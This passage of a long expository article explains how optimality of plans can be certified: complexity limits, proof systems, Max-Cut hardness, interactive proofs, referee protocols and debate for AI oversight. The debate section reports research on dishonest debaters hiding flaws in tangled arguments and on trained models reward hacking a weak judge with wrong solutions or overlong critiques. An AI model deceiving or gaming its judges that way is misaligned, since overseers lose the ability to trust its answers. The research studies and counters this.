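Papadimitriou and Steiglitz used questions like this to prove that checking a tour's optimality is coNP-complete. Deciding whether a road network contains a round trip through every town is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP. It remains NP-complete even if we already have a one-way journey by road through every town. Adding a 2-hour leg back to the start turns that journey into a tour like the planner's. The tour is optimal exactly when no round trip by road exists.

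Suppose that every optimal tour had a short certificate. To prove that a logical formula has no solution, a planner could translate the formula into a road map with a known tour and supply the certificate that this tour is optimal. The checker could repeat the translation quickly. The same method would work for every problem in NP, so every "no" answer would have a short proof and NP would equal coNP. If NP and coNP differ, some optimal tours have no short certificate in any format. More computing power wouldn't help the planner, because the obstacle is the length of the proof. However, a checker that can question the planner may not need to read a whole proof.

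A particular tour may still have a short proof of optimality, as the ten-town tour does. Its map has no circuit of fewer than five roads. If a round trip by road existed, we could number the towns 0 to 9 in the order it visits them. Each town has three roads and the trip uses two, so the third is a shortcut. A shortcut must join towns 4 or 5 places apart, since a shorter one would close a circuit of fewer than five roads. If every shortcut joined towns 5 places apart, then 0–5 and 1–6 would form a circuit of four with the roads 0–1 and 5–6. So some shortcut joins towns 4 places apart, say 0 and 4. Town 0's shortcut is then taken, so town 5 needs a shortcut to town 1 or town 9, and either one closes a circuit of four roads through 0, 4 and 5. Therefore no round trip by road exists, and the checker doesn't have to compare all 181,440 possible tours.

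### What depends on conjecture

The link between short certificates and NP = coNP is proven, but the conjecture that NP and coNP differ is not. Proving the conjecture would also prove that P and NP differ, because a fast method for answering a yes-or-no question also answers its opposite. Proving that P and NP differ wouldn't settle the conjecture, since they could differ even if every optimal tour had a short certificate.

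P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* on the blog Computational Complexity. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to live to see a proof, whether by a person or a machine. A proof would have to show that every efficient method fails, and Fortnow sees no good approach to that. A reader objected that mathematicians eventually proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, even though that also required ruling out every possible arrangement. Fortnow adds that the answer may matter little in practice, because P could equal NP through a method too slow to use, or differ from NP while solvers still handle the problems people care about.

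One reason to believe that P ≠ NP is that many people have looked for fast methods for NP-complete problems and failed. Bill Gasarch finds another reason more convincing in the Computational Complexity blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give fast methods for every problem in NP. Two other popular conjectures lacked this second kind of support. One was that finding the shortest distances between all pairs of *n* places takes essentially *n*³ steps, and the other was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of *n* numbers takes essentially *n*² steps. Both were found to be false in October 2026.

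A third conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, was refuted later that month. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula has a solution when each of its rules offers three alternatives. The hypothesis was that every method for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* > 0, where *n* is the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a method whose number of steps grows more slowly than this. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), this gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, whose best methods still take roughly 2ⁿ steps for *n* cities.

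The refutation also has no practical effect on 3-SAT. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version of OpenAI's method with the best proven running time tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Nor does the refutation affect the conjecture that NP and coNP differ, because that conjecture is about the length of proofs, not the time needed to find a solution.

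### The language of the proof

Suppose 21 parcels are so large that no two fit in the same van. A plan with 21 vans is optimal because 20 vans can't carry them all. This follows from the pigeonhole principle, but the length of the proof depends on the language the checker accepts.

In a proof system called resolution, each statement is a list of alternatives, such as "parcel 1 is in van 1, or in van 2, or in van 3". Its only rule combines "A or B" with "not A, or C" to give "B or C". Resolution is complete, meaning that it can refute any set of these statements that cannot all be true, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle grow exponentially with the number of vans.

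Cutting planes make the proof short. For one van, let *a*, *b* and *c* be 1 if the van carries the first, second or third parcel and 0 otherwise. No two parcels fit together, so *a* + *b* ≤ 1, *a* + *c* ≤ 1 and *b* + *c* ≤ 1. Adding these gives 2(*a* + *b* + *c*) ≤ 3, and dividing by 2 and rounding down gives *a* + *b* + *c* ≤ 1. To include a fourth parcel *d*, the planner doubles this last inequality and adds the three constraints that pair *d* with the earlier parcels. The sum is 3(*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) ≤ 5, and dividing by 3 and rounding down gives *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* ≤ 1.

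Repeating this step shows that each van carries at most one of the 21 parcels, so 20 vans carry at most 20. The proof uses each of the 4,200 pairwise constraints once, and its length grows only as about the cube of the number of vans. William Cook, Collette Coullard and György Turán published a short proof of this kind in 1987. VeriPB accepts such steps, so a planner that logs its proof in VeriPB can count parcels in a way that resolution doesn't allow.

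Pavel Pudlák proved in 1997 that cutting planes have hard cases too, since some contradictions need exponentially long cutting-plane proofs. A planner can then switch to a richer proof language, but nobody knows whether any single language has a short, quickly checkable refutation of every unsolvable formula. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in 1979 that such a language exists if and only if NP equals coNP. So a planner that finds no short proof in one language can't conclude that none exists in another.

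### Near-optimal plans

For some problems, proving that a plan is close to optimal is just as hard as proving that it is optimal. Max-Cut is the best-studied example. Suppose an engineer must give each of many radio transmitters one of two channels. Some pairs interfere if they share a channel, and the engineer wants to put as many of those pairs as possible on different channels. The checker then needs an upper bound on how many of those pairs any plan can separate.

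Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a relaxation for this problem in 1995. It gives each transmitter an arrow of length 1 that can point in any direction in a many-dimensional space. An interfering pair scores (1 − cos *θ*)/2, where *θ* is the angle between its arrows, so the score is 1 if the arrows point in opposite directions and 0 if they point the same way. Real plans correspond to arrows that all lie along one line, so the best relaxed score is an upper bound on the score of any real plan.

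For five transmitters in a ring, each interfering with its two neighbours, the best angle between neighbours is 144°. Each neighbouring pair then scores about 0.905, for a total of 4.52. The number of separated pairs is a whole number that can't exceed this total, so no plan separates more than four, and alternating the channels round the ring achieves four.

To turn the arrows into a plan, Goemans and Williamson divide them with a random plane through the centre and give each side one channel. They proved that in every network this plan separates, on average, at least 0.8786 times the relaxed score. The relaxed score is therefore at most 1/0.8786 times the true maximum. For example, if the best plan separates 74.2% of the interfering pairs, the relaxation gives a proof that no plan separates more than about 84.5%.

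Can another kind of certificate do better? Subhash Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell gave a conditional answer in the 2000s, which lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare explain. For any *ρ* between 0 and 1 and any small margin *ε*, it is NP-hard to distinguish two kinds of network:

- some plan separates at least 1/2 + *ρ*/2 − *ε* of the pairs
- no plan separates more than arccos(−*ρ*)/π + *ε* of them

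With *ρ* = 0.689, the two thresholds are about 0.845 and 0.742. Their ratio is 0.8786, the same as in the Goemans–Williamson guarantee. But the theorem assumes the Unique Games Conjecture, which Khot proposed in 2002. *Max-Cut without the Unique Games crutch* reported in August 2026 that, without this assumption, NP-hardness was known only for ratios above 16/17, or about 0.941.

A unique game is like a timetabling problem in which each team chooses a day. Each rule links two teams, and once the first has chosen, the second has exactly one permitted day. If some timetable satisfies every rule, it is easy to find, because one team's day determines the days of all the teams linked to it. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes NP-hard when even the best timetable may break a few rules.

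OpenAI released a proof in October 2026, and *OpenAI Math* (2026), a guide to the release, gives the exact statement. For any fixed *ε* and *δ* between 0 and 1/2, a fast translation turns every 3-SAT formula into a unique game with a fixed number of choices. If the formula has a solution, some assignment of choices satisfies at least a fraction 1 − *ε* of the rules. If it has no solution, no assignment satisfies more than a fraction *δ* of them.

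Together with the earlier theorem, this makes the thresholds of 0.845 and 0.742 unconditional. OpenAI also released a proof, which doesn't use unique games, that approximating Max-Cut within any fixed factor above the Goemans–Williamson constant is NP-hard.

These proofs also limit certificates. Suppose a short certificate could prove that no plan separates 84.4% whenever the true maximum was about 74.2%. As in the argument about tours, a planner could then use these certificates to prove that formulas have no solution, and NP would equal coNP. If NP and coNP differ, no type of short certificate can improve on the Goemans–Williamson bound by a fixed amount for all such networks. A planner with an optimal plan may therefore be able to prove only that the plan achieves at least about 88% of the maximum.

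A similar limit applies when a firm must post guards so that every corridor has a guard at one or both ends. If *k* corridors share no ends, every valid plan needs at least *k* guards. If every other corridor shares an end with one of these *k*, guards at both ends of the *k* corridors cover every corridor. That plan uses 2*k* guards, which is provably at most twice the minimum. OpenAI proved that guaranteeing any fixed factor below 2 is NP-hard, even on simple networks.

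In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reported that the Unique Games proof came with a formal certificate that Lean could check, but that apparently nobody had yet understood the proof. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

### Good plans without good bounds

Worst-case results may depend on rare, contrived problems. The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, introduced in 1975 to study disordered magnets, suggests that proving a solution optimal can also be harder than finding it in typical cases.

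A manager is planning how to divide *n* people into two teams. Each pair has a random number, positive if they work well together and negative if they don't. A plan's score is the sum of the numbers for pairs on the same team minus the sum for pairs on different teams. After a standard adjustment for *n*, the best possible score is almost always close to 1.526 when *n* is large.

In 2019 Andrea Montanari described a fast method that comes as close to this optimum as the user wants, provided the model has a property that physicists widely accept it has. The method's number of steps grows in proportion to *n*², the size of the table of numbers. *OpenAI Math* also lists a proof that QAOA, a quantum algorithm, attains the optimum for very large systems.

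Proving an upper bound for a particular table is harder. The simplest relaxation represents the teams by +1 and −1, then allows any numbers whose squares average 1. The checker can quickly calculate the maximum of this relaxed problem, but it is close to 2. With this bound, the checker can confirm only that a nearly optimal plan scoring 1.526 achieves at least about 76% of what is possible.

Afonso Bandeira, Dmitriy Kunisky and Alexander Wein gave evidence in 2019 that no fast method can typically prove any fixed bound below 2. Their argument uses random tables altered to hide a division that scores nearly 2. A sound method can't prove a bound of 1.9 for an altered table, because the hidden division scores higher. If the method usually proved that bound for ordinary tables, it could be used to identify the altered ones. They showed that a broad class of tests, based on polynomials of low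 degree, can't detect the alteration. Such tests match the best known fast methods for many similar problems, but this doesn't prove that every fast method fails.

Later work supports the same conclusion. In 2020, Mrinalkanti Ghosh, Fernando Jeronimo and colleagues proved that sum-of-squares, a large family of stronger relaxations, also fails to get appreciably below 2, even when the relaxed problems are far too large to solve quickly. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025) studied Max-Cut on random networks in which every point has the same number of links, either three or four. It used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly modifies programs, to construct networks of up to 163 points that give limits on what fast methods can certify. These limits depend on a conjecture and match the best known upper bounds to about the third decimal place.

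The evidence from altered tables covers only certificates that a fast method can find, so it doesn't rule out short certificates that only a very powerful planner could find. There is a precedent in random 3-SAT formulas. A formula with more rules is easier to prove unsolvable, and the best known fast methods need roughly *n*^1.5 rules for *n* variables. Uriel Feige, Jeong Han Kim and Eran Ofek showed in 2006 that short proofs usually exist with only about *n*^1.4 rules, although nobody knows how to find them quickly. For a million variables, ignoring constant factors, the requirement drops from a billion rules to about 250 million.

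### A bound on every method

Despite these limits, a planner can still prove optimality in particular cases, as the proof for the 85,900-city tour showed. A single proof can cover infinitely many possible plans. In matrix multiplication, a plan is a method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers, and better plans use fewer arithmetic operations.

The standard method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables needs *n*³ multiplications, or eight for two-by-two tables. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use seven. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of larger tables reduces the number of multiplications to about *n*^2.81. By August 2026 researchers had lowered the exponent to 2.37117, according to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). In October OpenAI lowered it to 2.25, or 9/4, and released a formal proof in Lean. Shpilka (2026) then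 explained the method and gave an explicit version in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

Gasarch had thought 2.37117 too ugly a number to be the final answer, but 9/4, or 2.25, seemed neat enough. If nobody had improved on 9/4 for about 35 days, he would have begun to suspect that it was optimal. It had never occurred to him that someone might prove it was optimal.

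OpenAI released a proof of a lower bound on 24 November, seven weeks after the method was released. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the 111-page paper, which refutes the long-standing conjecture that multiplying tables takes hardly longer than writing down their entries. The paper proves that any method built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions to multiply two tables with *n* rows and columns. For tables with a thousand rows and columns, that is about 2.8 million, compared with a billion for the standard method. The exponent in the lower bound matches the method's, but both describe growth as *n* increases without limit, so the match doesn't show that any particular program is the fastest for tables of a given size.

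A lower bound on every method isn't always so close to the best known method. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP from the same week concern the permanent, a sum of products of entries in an *n* × *n* table. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that, by Anthropic's proof, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. Aaronson notes that this bound is still far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations of the best known method. AI systems also fail on most such questions. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received for the October release.

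The matrix multiplication bound also applies only when each operation on whole numbers or fractions counts as a single step, so it doesn't cover methods that manipulate individual bits. Gasarch reports that most experts expect the same exponent to hold for those methods but don't expect a proof for a long time.

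## Can the checker learn more by questioning the planner or a rival?

A written certificate has to cover every possible objection in advance, and for some optimal plans it may be too long for anyone to read. A checker that can ask questions only has to read the answers to those it chooses to ask. If the planner can't predict the questions, a few may be enough to expose a false claim that a plan is optimal.

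### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a checker questions a planner with unlimited computing power, then accepts or rejects its claim. The checker must work quickly but may choose its questions at random. An honest planner can always convince the checker of a true claim, while a dishonest one has a small chance of getting a false claim accepted. Repeating the process can make that chance as small as needed.

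According to lecture notes from Georgetown University, the method seems to need both interaction and randomness. Without randomness, the planner could work out the questions in advance and write down all the answers, and those answers would be an ordinary certificate. Randomness without interaction probably adds little.

IP is the class of yes-or-no problems that have interactive proofs. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP equals PSPACE. Bylander showed that deciding whether a plan of at most *k* steps exists is in PSPACE. Deciding whether no such plan exists is also in PSPACE, because a program can reverse its answer without using more memory. To confirm that the shortest plan has 17 steps, the checker asks for one interactive proof that a plan of at most 17 steps exists and another that no plan of at most 16 steps does. This also works for whole-number costs and for plans too long to write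 down.

Shamir's proof builds on sum-check, a protocol that lets the checker confirm the sum of a formula's values without adding them up. For example, if *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, the formula *f*(*x*, *y*) = 3*x* + 2*xy* + *y* has the four values 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the planner claims a sum of 10.

1. The planner adds *f*(*x*, 0) and *f*(*x*, 1) and sends the result, 8*x* + 1. The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1 + 9 = 10.
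2. The checker picks *x* = 5 at random. The planner's formula gives 41, so the planner must now show that *f*(5, 0) + *f*(5, 1) = 41.
3. The planner sends *f*(5, *y*) = 11*y* + 15. The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 15 + 26 = 41.
4. The checker picks *y* = 2, for which the planner's formula gives 37. It works out *f*(5, 2) = 15 + 20 + 2 = 37 for itself and accepts.

Suppose the planner had claimed a sum of 12. It can't send 8*x* + 1, so it sends 8*x* + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12. At *x* = 5 this gives 42, which is also false. To defend it, the planner sends 12*y* + 15, whose values add up to 42. But at *y* = 2 this gives 39, while *f*(5, 2) is 37, so the checker rejects the claim. The checker would have accepted the claim if it had picked *y* = 0, where 12*y* + 15 and the true formula agree. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the planner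 has at most one lucky number in each round.

Real protocols keep the numbers small by using remainders after division by a large prime *p*. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) proves that if a formula has *m* variables, each with an exponent of at most *d*, the checker accepts a false claim with probability at most *md*/*p*. For 60 variables with exponents of 1 and a prime near 10²⁰, that probability is less than one in 10¹⁸.

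To apply sum-check to a tour, the checker encodes candidate tours as bit strings and turns the problem's rules into an arithmetic formula, writing *ab* for "*a* and *b*" and 1 − *a* for "not *a*". The formula equals 1 for every valid tour shorter than the proposed one and 0 for every other string. The proposed tour is optimal exactly when the formula's sum over all strings is zero.

Plans that may be exponentially long need an extra stage. Bylander's halving method turns the question into nested statements of the form "for some halfway state, both halves are possible", and these statements become sums and products. The products raise the exponents, so extra rounds replace powers such as *x*² with *x*, which is safe because *x*² = *x* when *x* is 0 or 1.

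### What the planner must compute

With 60 yes-or-no variables, the planner's first message in sum-check requires adding up about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ values. Each later message requires half as many values as the one before, so all the messages together require about twice as many as the first. The protocol makes the planner go through every possibility, even if a solver found the best plan by using bounds to skip nearly all of them.

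Shamir's full protocol requires even more work from the planner. According to MIT, if a computation uses *S* units of memory, the planner needs at least 2^(*S* log *S*) steps to prove the result. With *S* = 60, that is more than 10¹⁰⁶ steps.

Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023), in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, attribute the lack of practical use to this kind of enumeration. They built a solver that counts the solutions of logical formulas using binary decision diagrams, and designed a protocol that reuses those diagrams. The protocol adds work proportional to the work of solving, and the checker's time is negligible. In their experiments, the chance of accepting a wrong answer was at most one in 10¹⁰.

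*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) does the same for resolution proofs, which can be exponentially longer than the formulas they refute. The checker's running time is proportional to the length of the formula. On formulas with up to 250 variables, the checker was several orders of magnitude faster than a conventional proof checker, but answering its questions took about 150 times as long as solving the formula.

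In the protocol, the checker questions two provers that must not communicate with each other. Because the checker can't confirm that they aren't communicating, Czerner and colleagues recommend the protocol for catching errors but not for guarding against deliberate deception.

A doubly efficient proof limits the planner's work as well as the checker's. The best-known protocol, GKR, applies sum-check in turn to each layer of a computation, where layers are stages that must follow one another. The planner's work grows as a fixed power of the size of the computation. The checker's work depends mainly on the size of the input and the number of layers. GKR therefore saves the checker the most work when many calculations can run at once. It saves less on A* because each choice of state depends on earlier ones.

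Such a proof confirms that a program ran correctly, so it shows that a plan is optimal only if the program always returns optimal plans. LeanPlan is guaranteed to do this, so a proof that it ran correctly would show that the plan it returned is optimal.

Cryptography can make these proofs very short, but a planner strong enough to break the cryptography could then cheat. Producing a proof also takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the original computation, according to *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, a one-minute search would need about a week of proving.

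### Program checking

Most planners only produce plans, so they can't answer sum-check's questions. *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) proposed checkers that ask a program only for more answers of the kind it already gives. The checker accepts if the program is right on every input, and very probably reports a bug if the answer being checked is wrong. A grant abstract on Grantome describes this as a compromise between testing, which gives no mathematical guarantee, and proving a whole program correct, which is hard.

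When the plan is a shortest route, the checker can ask whether its parts are also shortest. In the road example, suppose the planner proposes going from the depot to the mill and on to the shop, a length of 9. The checker then asks for the shortest route from the depot to the mill. If the planner gives the route by the bridge, with length 3, it contradicts its own proposal, which used a road of length 4 for that part. Replacing that road with the route by the bridge gives the optimal route, with length 8.

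Passing this test doesn't prove that a route is optimal. Suppose roads of length 2 run from *A* to *B* and from *B* to *C*, and a direct road from *A* to *C* has length 3. Each road on the route through *B* is the shortest way between its ends, but the whole route is 1 longer than the direct road. For a small map, the checker can ask for the distance from every place to the destination and compare the answers for the two ends of every road, which amounts to checking a table of distances. A planning problem with 10¹⁸ states would require too many comparisons.

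Program checking also assumes that the program's answer to a question doesn't depend on earlier questions. A strategic planner that remembers the conversation can choose each answer to fit its earlier ones.

### Rival planners

The simplest way to use a rival is to have it look for a better plan, which the checker can confirm is better without trusting the rival. If the rival finds none, how strongly this suggests that the original plan is optimal depends on how capable the rival is and how much its search differs from the planner's. For example, two planners trained on the same routes may miss the same shortcut.

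A rival can also dispute a lower bound without having a better plan. Suppose the planner reports that an agreed program computed a bound of 17, but a rival that ran the same program reports 15. The program takes a trillion steps, too many for the checker to repeat.

The checker asks both planners for the state of the computation at the halfway point. If their answers match, their first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first half. The checker then halves that stretch and repeats the process. For a computation of about a trillion steps, a single step remains after about 40 rounds, because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. The checker carries out that step itself and rejects any planner whose result was wrong. Instead of sending the computer's whole memory each time, the planners can send a hash, a short fingerprint of the data that commits them to its contents.

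According to *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), the checker is guaranteed the right answer if at least one planner is honest. That planner must also be able to carry out the computation. If both planners wrongly report 17, there is no dispute and the checker accepts the error.

*Refereed Learning* (2025) describes protocols that rely on this assumption as simpler and significantly more efficient than those for a single untrusted party, and notes that one is in commercial use. *SafeComp* (2020) describes another, TrueBit, in which the referee is a program on a blockchain.

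Arun and colleagues adapted the method to training and running neural networks. Their referee first finds the training step where two companies' results diverge, then the first operation in that step where they differ, such as a matrix multiplication. Repeating that one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. The whole procedure, including running everything twice, takes less than ten times the computing power of a single run.

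This only works if honest parties get exactly the same numbers. Computers round after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and different processors may add in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote software that makes every processor use the same order. It made running and training a small language model about 60% slower.

### Debate

Some disputes about plans have no formal rules to settle them, such as whether it is reasonable to allow ten minutes for each delivery or whether customers will accept a van at six in the morning. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for such questions. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and narrow their disagreement to a point that a human judge can decide.

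The theory behind debate starts from problems that do have formal rules. Suppose a planner says that no plan of at most a million steps reaches the goal, and a rival says that one does. The rival's plan may be too long for the judge to read, so the rival names only the state halfway through it, and the planner picks the half that it considers impossible. The rival then names the state in the middle of that half, and so on. After about 20 rounds, the judge only has to check whether a single action leads from one state to the next.

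If the plan exists, a rival with unlimited computing power can win by naming states along it. If it doesn't, at least one half of the route is impossible whichever state the rival names, and an equally powerful planner can always pick that half. Games of this kind can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

Interactive proofs with one planner cover the same class of problems, but they don't work when the check depends on human judgement. Sum-check needed the value of *f* at *x* = 5 and *y* = 2, and a person can't say whether customers would accept a plan in which a yes-or-no choice equals 5. The judge in a debate considers only real cases. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work by the number of bits of the debate that the judge must inspect, and finds that this number can be very small even for complex problems.

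Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two systems of equal ability, at least one of them truthful. They show that one planner can be enough if errors in a small fraction of the human judgements would not change the conclusion. The checker then has to verify only some of those judgements.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

Real debaters have limited computing power. A dishonest one can split a false claim into a hundred sub-claims, at least one of which must be false, so that neither side can find the flaw. The honest opponent knows the argument is wrong but can't say where. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unintentionally in early experiments.

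*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task to estimating probabilities. The prover splits the claim into sub-claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one of these estimates and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If neither side can find the flaw, the estimator can express mild doubt about every sub-claim, and the prover can't show that any particular estimate is wrong. For example, if all hundred sub-claims must be true and each has an independent 99% chance, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right.

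The same doubts would also defeat a correct argument of this form. The protocol therefore guarantees success to an honest prover only if the prover's argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. An honest estimator can beat false arguments on average, whether or not they are stable, using about as much computing power as the prover. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

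In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) replace the probabilities with a simpler choice. The opponent either objects that the argument is too sensitive to errors or picks one sub-claim to debate further. Suppose a modelling assumption counts as justified if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it, and the planner says that two-thirds do. If the assumption isn't justified, at least a sixth of all the papers are wrongly counted in that two-thirds, so an opponent who checks one of the supposedly supporting papers at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false sub-claim. If the planner instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, one error could overturn the majority, so the opponent can object and win.

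With 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, checking everything would take 970,299 judgements. If the opponent has a one-in-four chance of choosing a false sub-claim at each level, it reaches a false claim at the bottom about once in 4³ = 64 debates. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better without using knowledge of how the human judgements work.

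Many proofs of optimality are sensitive to a single error. In branch and bound, a better plan in any one case refutes the whole claim, so one wrong case can invalidate a proof with a thousand cases. Debate protocols that require stability work best for arguments that still hold without some of their evidence, such as those about whether a cost estimate is reasonable.

### Experiments with weaker judges

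Experiments on debate have mostly used questions with known answers, such as reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, not claims that a plan is optimal. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results up to 2024. Debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

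*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) returned to the case in which the judge sees everything. A strong model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle and argued for its answer. A critic, another copy of the same model, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The table shows how much the judge's score improved over a version without the critic. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

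| Task | Debater | Judge | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and the two small changes could be due to chance. Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to show that this is true in general. Debate helped mainly by reducing the number of wrong answers that judges accepted. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough.

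The weakest judges may do better if the two sides cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their differences step by step towards a consensus. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average, but the two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

Carro and colleagues tested human judges in five experiments with 507 people. They chose little-known scientific and technological developments and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements in three short turns each. The share of judges who chose the correct statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When only one side argued, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Debate helped, but 57.6% is not far above the 50%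 expected from guessing. Weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Weaker AI judges mostly showed no comparable gain. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

Debaters may behave differently once training rewards them for winning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on difficult mathematics problems, using the votes of a weaker judge model as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When they also trained the same model as a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.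 The judge could solve only 66.7% of the problems.

Critics can exploit the judge too. In early runs, they wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this, but it may leave an honest critic too little room to explain a subtle error.

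## What can sampling establish about a plan's quality?

A checker without a proof or a rival planner to question can still generate alternative plans and compare their quality with the proposed plan's. If none is better, the conclusions the checker can draw depend on how it chose the alternatives.

### Random alternatives

Suppose a checker draws 299 plans at random and finds none better than the proposed one. If 1% or more of all plans were better, the chance of drawing none of them would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%. The checker can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of plans are better. In general, if none of *N* random plans is better, the upper limit on the fraction of better plans is about 3/*N* at the same confidence.

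These percentages depend on the sampling rule. If the rule generates some plans more often than others, "1% of plans" means 1% of what the rule generates, and plans it never generates don't count.

Even if only a small percentage of possible plans are better, that can be a huge number of plans. A van with 20 stops has about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible tours, so about 6 × 10¹⁴ better ones may remain after 299 draws, and about 180 billion after a million draws.

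Another problem is that sampling estimates a plan's rank among the alternatives, while the checker needs its optimality gap. Suppose the 20 stops are 1 km apart on a ring road. The shortest tour goes round once and covers 20 km. The planner proposes driving to every third stop, which takes the van round three times and covers 60 km. Random tours average about 105 km, because the next stop is usually on a distant part of the ring. By a normal approximation, only about one in 10,000 is shorter than 60 km, so 299 random tours would probably include none, and the plan would pass the test despite being three times as long as necessary.

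### Estimating the optimum from many runs

Heuristic methods, fast planners that offer no guarantee, usually produce better alternatives than random choice. If a checker runs one from many random starting points, the pattern of final costs may suggest how much lower the optimum is. McRoberts (1971) used extreme-value distributions for this purpose in *A Search Model for Evaluating Combinatorially Explosive Problems*.

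The idea comes from a theorem about the lowest of many independent random draws. If the costs have a lower limit and behave regularly near it, the lowest draw approximately follows a Weibull distribution:

P(cost ≤ *x*) = 1 − exp(−((*x* − *a*)/*b*)^*c*).

Here *a* is the lower limit, *b* measures the spread and *c* the shape. The checker treats the final cost of each run as the lowest of many draws, fits the curve to these costs, and takes *a* as its estimate of the optimum.

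*Interval estimation of a global optimum for large combinatorial problems* (Golden and Alt, 1979) derives confidence intervals from such runs. Whatever the shape *c*, a run has a probability of 1/e, or about 37%, of ending above *a* + *b*, so *n* independent runs all do so with probability e⁻ⁿ. The optimum is therefore at most *b* below the lowest cost found, with probability 1 − e⁻ⁿ. If the lowest cost in ten runs is 1,020 and the fitted *b* is 30, the optimum lies between 990 and 1,020 with a stated confidence above 99.99%. Unlike conformal intervals, these intervals don't require past problems with known optima.

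That confidence is far too high. It accounts for the chance of ten unlucky runs, but not for the chance that the Weibull curve is wrong or for error in *b*, which the checker estimated from the same ten numbers.

It is easy to see why people want such estimates. Rardin and Uzsoy (2001), in *Experimental Evaluation of Heuristic Optimization Algorithms*, explain that researchers must evaluate most heuristics for large problems by experiment, because theory covers only some classic models. Giddings, in *A unified approach to statistical quality assessment in heuristic combinatorial optimization*, adds that the problems people want to solve grow along with computing power. But the statistical assumptions are hard to defend:

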